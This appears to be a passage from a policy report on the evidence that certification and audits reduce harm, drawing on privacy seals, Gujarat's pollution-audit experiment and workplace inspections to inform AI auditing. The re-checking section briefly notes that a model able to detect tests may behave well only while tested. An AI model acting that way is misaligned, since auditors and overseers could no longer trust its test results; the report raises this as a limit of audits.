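Selection can also mean that certified firms are worse than average. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, which first appeared in 2006, Benjamin Edelman compared lists of websites that held privacy seals with the results of automated tests by SiteAdvisor, a company that looked for websites that sent spam or distributed unwanted software. Among websites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known provider, 5.4% were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the other websites he examined.

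Edelman's explanation was that a website with something to hide has more to gain from a seal than one that people already trust. If a certifier's standards are low, such websites can easily get a seal, and visitors who rely on it will be worse off than if they had ignored it. He did not show that the seals made websites behave badly. Websites certified by BBBOnLine, a stricter scheme, were slightly more trustworthy than average. An AI certificate with an easy test could likewise attract the suppliers that most need to reassure their customers.

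In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with TRUSTe, which had told the public that it recertified every client each year. The FTC alleged that it had failed to do so in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its process. Websites had kept current seals without the annual review, but the case did not establish whether the missing reviews would have protected anyone.

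### Ranking the evidence

*The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls*, a University of Oxford report, says that nobody can measure the value of complying with security standards in a scientific or verifiable way. This is fair about certificates, because none of the evidence above separates the effect of holding a certificate from the effect of being the kind of firm that gets one. But it is too pessimistic about individual controls, which several independent studies suggest reduce harm. Supporters of AI certification can therefore cite security as proof that well-run controls reduce harm, but not that certification does.

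The table ranks the evidence from strongest to weakest by how much it shows about real harm and how well it rules out other explanations.

| Rank | Evidence | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 18 studies in the Journal of Cyber Policy review | Some controls reduce breaches and claims, especially if firms run them well | Mostly correlations, and about controls rather than certificates |
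| 2 | Edelman's comparison of websites | A lax seal can be a sign of a worse website | Does not show what effect the seal had |
| 3 | Badva and colleagues' 45 breaches | Basic controls could stop many attacks early | Judged with hindsight, and only on breached organisations |
| 4 | The assessments by Such and colleagues | Basic controls address most common technical weaknesses | Paper models and near-perfect use of the controls |
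| 5 | Insurance claims and St James's Place's incidents | Organisations with Cyber Essentials may suffer fewer losses | No published counts and no matched comparison |
| 6 | PCI DSS compliance after a breach | Breached companies had weaker controls | The breach itself can count as proof of non-compliance |
| 7 | HITRUST's breach rates | Few certified environments report breaches | No comparison group |
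| 8 | The absence of ISO/IEC 27001 holders from lists of large breaches | Almost nothing | Chance predicts the same result |
| 9 | Share prices after ISO/IEC 27001 certification | Investors may value a certificate | Does not measure harm |

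## What studies of audits in other fields show

Researchers have rarely tested security certification by experiment, but economists have run a randomised trial of pollution audits in India, and American safety regulators have chosen some workplaces for inspection at random. In pollution control and workplace safety, researchers can also measure the harm without relying on the auditor's report.

### The Gujarat experiment

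The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different way of hiring the auditors.

Each plant had always chosen and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The rules required audit teams to have scientific qualifications and be recertified every two years, barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to disqualify an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one would have cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant.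 Many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
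| Payment | The plant paid, 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings matched the re-checks |

Near the end, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The colleges would have found the same cluster if it came from plants spending only enough to comply.

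Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings nearly halves it, though the researchers argue that those readings were genuine because the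 plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts. These plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, compared with less than 10% of the time for readings below 1.5 times the limit.

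The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, auditors could collect a higher fee and still invent readings. And if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks.

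Gujarat adopted the reform statewide in 2015, and software now assigns the auditors. In *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, 3ie, which supported the study, attributes the adoption partly to unusual local conditions, including a court-ordered audit system and broad agreement that it was failing. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

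In a companion experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the rate of government inspections at some Gujarat plants and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). The paper estimates that the regulator's usual inspections, which targeted the plants it expected to be dirtiest, reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Choosing which plants to inspect at random wastes many visits on clean ones, even though assigning auditors at random is useful because it stops a plant from choosing a lenient one.

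### Workplace inspections in California and beyond

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the regulator had not chosen. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The improvement seemed to last at least five years, and the researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or put firms out of business.

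The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the firms' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep better records, which can look like a rise in injuries. After the federal regulator fined a few large plants for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

A review by the U.S. Department of Labor rates the study's causal evidence as only "moderate". The regulator chose firms by lottery, but the study was not a full randomised trial. The researchers did not have the list the regulator drew from, so they built the comparison group themselves, matching firms by industry, region and size.

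Studies of federal inspections have produced less clear results. *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016) found no statistically significant effect in a randomised trial at 2,520 worksites. But the trial could rule out only a fall in injury rates of more than 40%, so it could easily have missed a fall of 9%.

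Levine's team then studied a federal programme that had used a lottery to choose among 13,251 workplaces. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that inspections reduced serious injuries by about 4% in the analysis the researchers had specified in advance. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), puts the reduction at 9% over five years.

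The estimates cover different periods, and the lower one does not adjust for the 24% of unchosen workplaces that inspectors visited within three years anyway. Those visits probably made the two groups look more alike. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), the researchers present the 9% figure as evidence that the California result holds more widely, but the planned analysis supports a smaller and less certain benefit. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (2019) adds some support. Using the injury-rate cut-off above which the regulator targeted workplaces, it also found that inspections reduced injuries serious enough to keep people off work.

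Together, these studies suggest that inspections prevent a modest share of injuries. However, the inspectors worked for a government that could fine the firm, so the results are better evidence for compulsory inspection of AI systems than for audits that suppliers buy to reassure customers.

### A certificate for managing safety

OHSAS 18001 is a closer parallel to ISO/IEC 42001. It was a voluntary management-system standard for workplace safety and the basis for ISO 45001, which replaced it. OHSAS 18001 required certain processes and procedures but did not set a maximum injury rate.

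*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification bodies' records from 1995 to 2016 with government data on injuries at American workplaces. BSI, which sells such certificates, says in *Prioritizing people* that the study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, a selection effect. To estimate what certification added, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how their injuries changed. They concluded that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%.

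The hypothetical figures below, in injuries per 100 workers, show how this method works.

| Workplaces | Before certification | After certification |
|---|---|---|
| All uncertified | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Uncertified but similar to the certified ones | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Certified | 4.0 | 2.8 |

The fairest comparison is between certified workplaces, whose injury rate after certification is 2.8, and similar uncertified workplaces, whose rate is 3.5. This gives a reduction of 20%. Certified workplaces have 36% fewer injuries than uncertified ones in general, but they already had 20% fewer before certification. Their own rate falls by 30% after certification, but it would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, as it did at the similar workplaces.

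Matching can account only for differences that the researchers can observe. If a new manager tightened safety and applied for a certificate in the same year, the study would attribute the effects of both to the certificate.

*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001* challenges the result. It compared certified workplaces with 12,297 others and found that the certified ones had 14% fewer severe accidents two years before certification and 15% fewer at a three-year follow-up. A further 20% reduction from certification would have widened the gap to about 31%, which is above the 25% upper limit of the study's 95% confidence interval. Safer workplaces may have been more likely to apply, or workplaces may have improved while preparing for certification, in which case the standard helped before they were certified.

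However, Lo, Pagell and colleagues found in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (2014) that safety improved after certification at 211 listed American manufacturers, especially those with complex operations. A management standard may therefore reduce harm, but the evidence is mixed.

Levine's testimony describes another way that selection can mislead. An American safety programme admits only workplaces with below-average injury rates, so its members will look safe even if the programme does nothing. If 100 average firms adopt its methods and the methods are useless, some will still have fewer injuries two years later by luck. Only those firms can join, so the programme's members will appear to have improved. An AI certificate that requires a good test score could look effective for the same reason.

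### Who picks and pays the auditor

Current rules on AI auditors' independence look much like Gujarat's old ones, because the client still usually chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat's experience suggests that such rules can fail badly when nobody checks the auditor's work.

Random assignment could work for products such as AI payroll agents. A regulator or an industry body could keep a list of qualified testers, charge each supplier a fixed fee and assign the tester. Random assignment would be harder for frontier developers, because few auditors are qualified and each needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is costly.

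Gujarat's auditors also measured the same pollutants by standard procedures. AI auditors often choose their own tests, so they would need shared tests before being randomly assigned to suppliers. Otherwise, a supplier might pass or fail depending on which auditor it got.

### Re-checking the auditor's work

An AI auditor's test can be easy to re-check if the supplier keeps the same version available. Suppose a payroll agent leaks data in 1% of encounters with hostile web pages, and two testers each run 1,000 independent trials. Each will find about ten leaks, and the standard deviation of the difference between their counts is:

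√(2 × 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 4.4

Two honest testers will therefore differ by nine or more only about one time in 20. If the auditor reports two leaks and the re-checker finds 20, somebody should investigate. Results that cluster just below the pass mark would be another warning sign, as they were in Gujarat.

But a re-check can't correct a weakness that both tests share. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its pollution controls for the day. The colleges re-checked plants unannounced, which made this harder. A model that can detect tests may behave well for both the auditor and the re-checker, even if the supplier gets no warning of the second test.

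### Acting on the results

Gujarat's plants cut their pollution where an honest audit report was likely to bring a severe penalty. For most AI audits, the only comparable pressure would come from customers. If customers ask only whether the payroll supplier has a report, the supplier has little reason to fix the failures it describes. A regulator could do more, but fining companies for not getting an audit would not have the same effect as penalising them for what an audit found.

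Experience with inspections also suggests that auditors need some freedom to decide where to look. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the federal regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect. An AI auditor might likewise concentrate on agents that can move money or read salaries.

### When nobody agrees how to measure the harm

In all these studies, researchers could judge the audits using evidence other than the audits' own findings. A chemist can remeasure the pollution in waste water, and insurers record injury claims for their own purposes. A few AI harms can also be measured independently. If a payroll agent sends wages to the wrong account, bank records will show it, so researchers could test whether audited agents make this mistake less often than unaudited ones.

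Leaks are harder to count because the victims may never find out. An audit may also prompt a supplier to record more of them, so its incident count could rise while its agent became safer, as happened with injury logs. To count cases of bias in hiring, people would first have to agree on which differences in selection rates are unfair. There may be no catastrophic misuse of a frontier model to count until it is too late. Random assignment, re-checks and penalties could still make auditors report test results more honestly, but without an independent count of the harm, researchers couldn't tell whether honest reports had reduced it.
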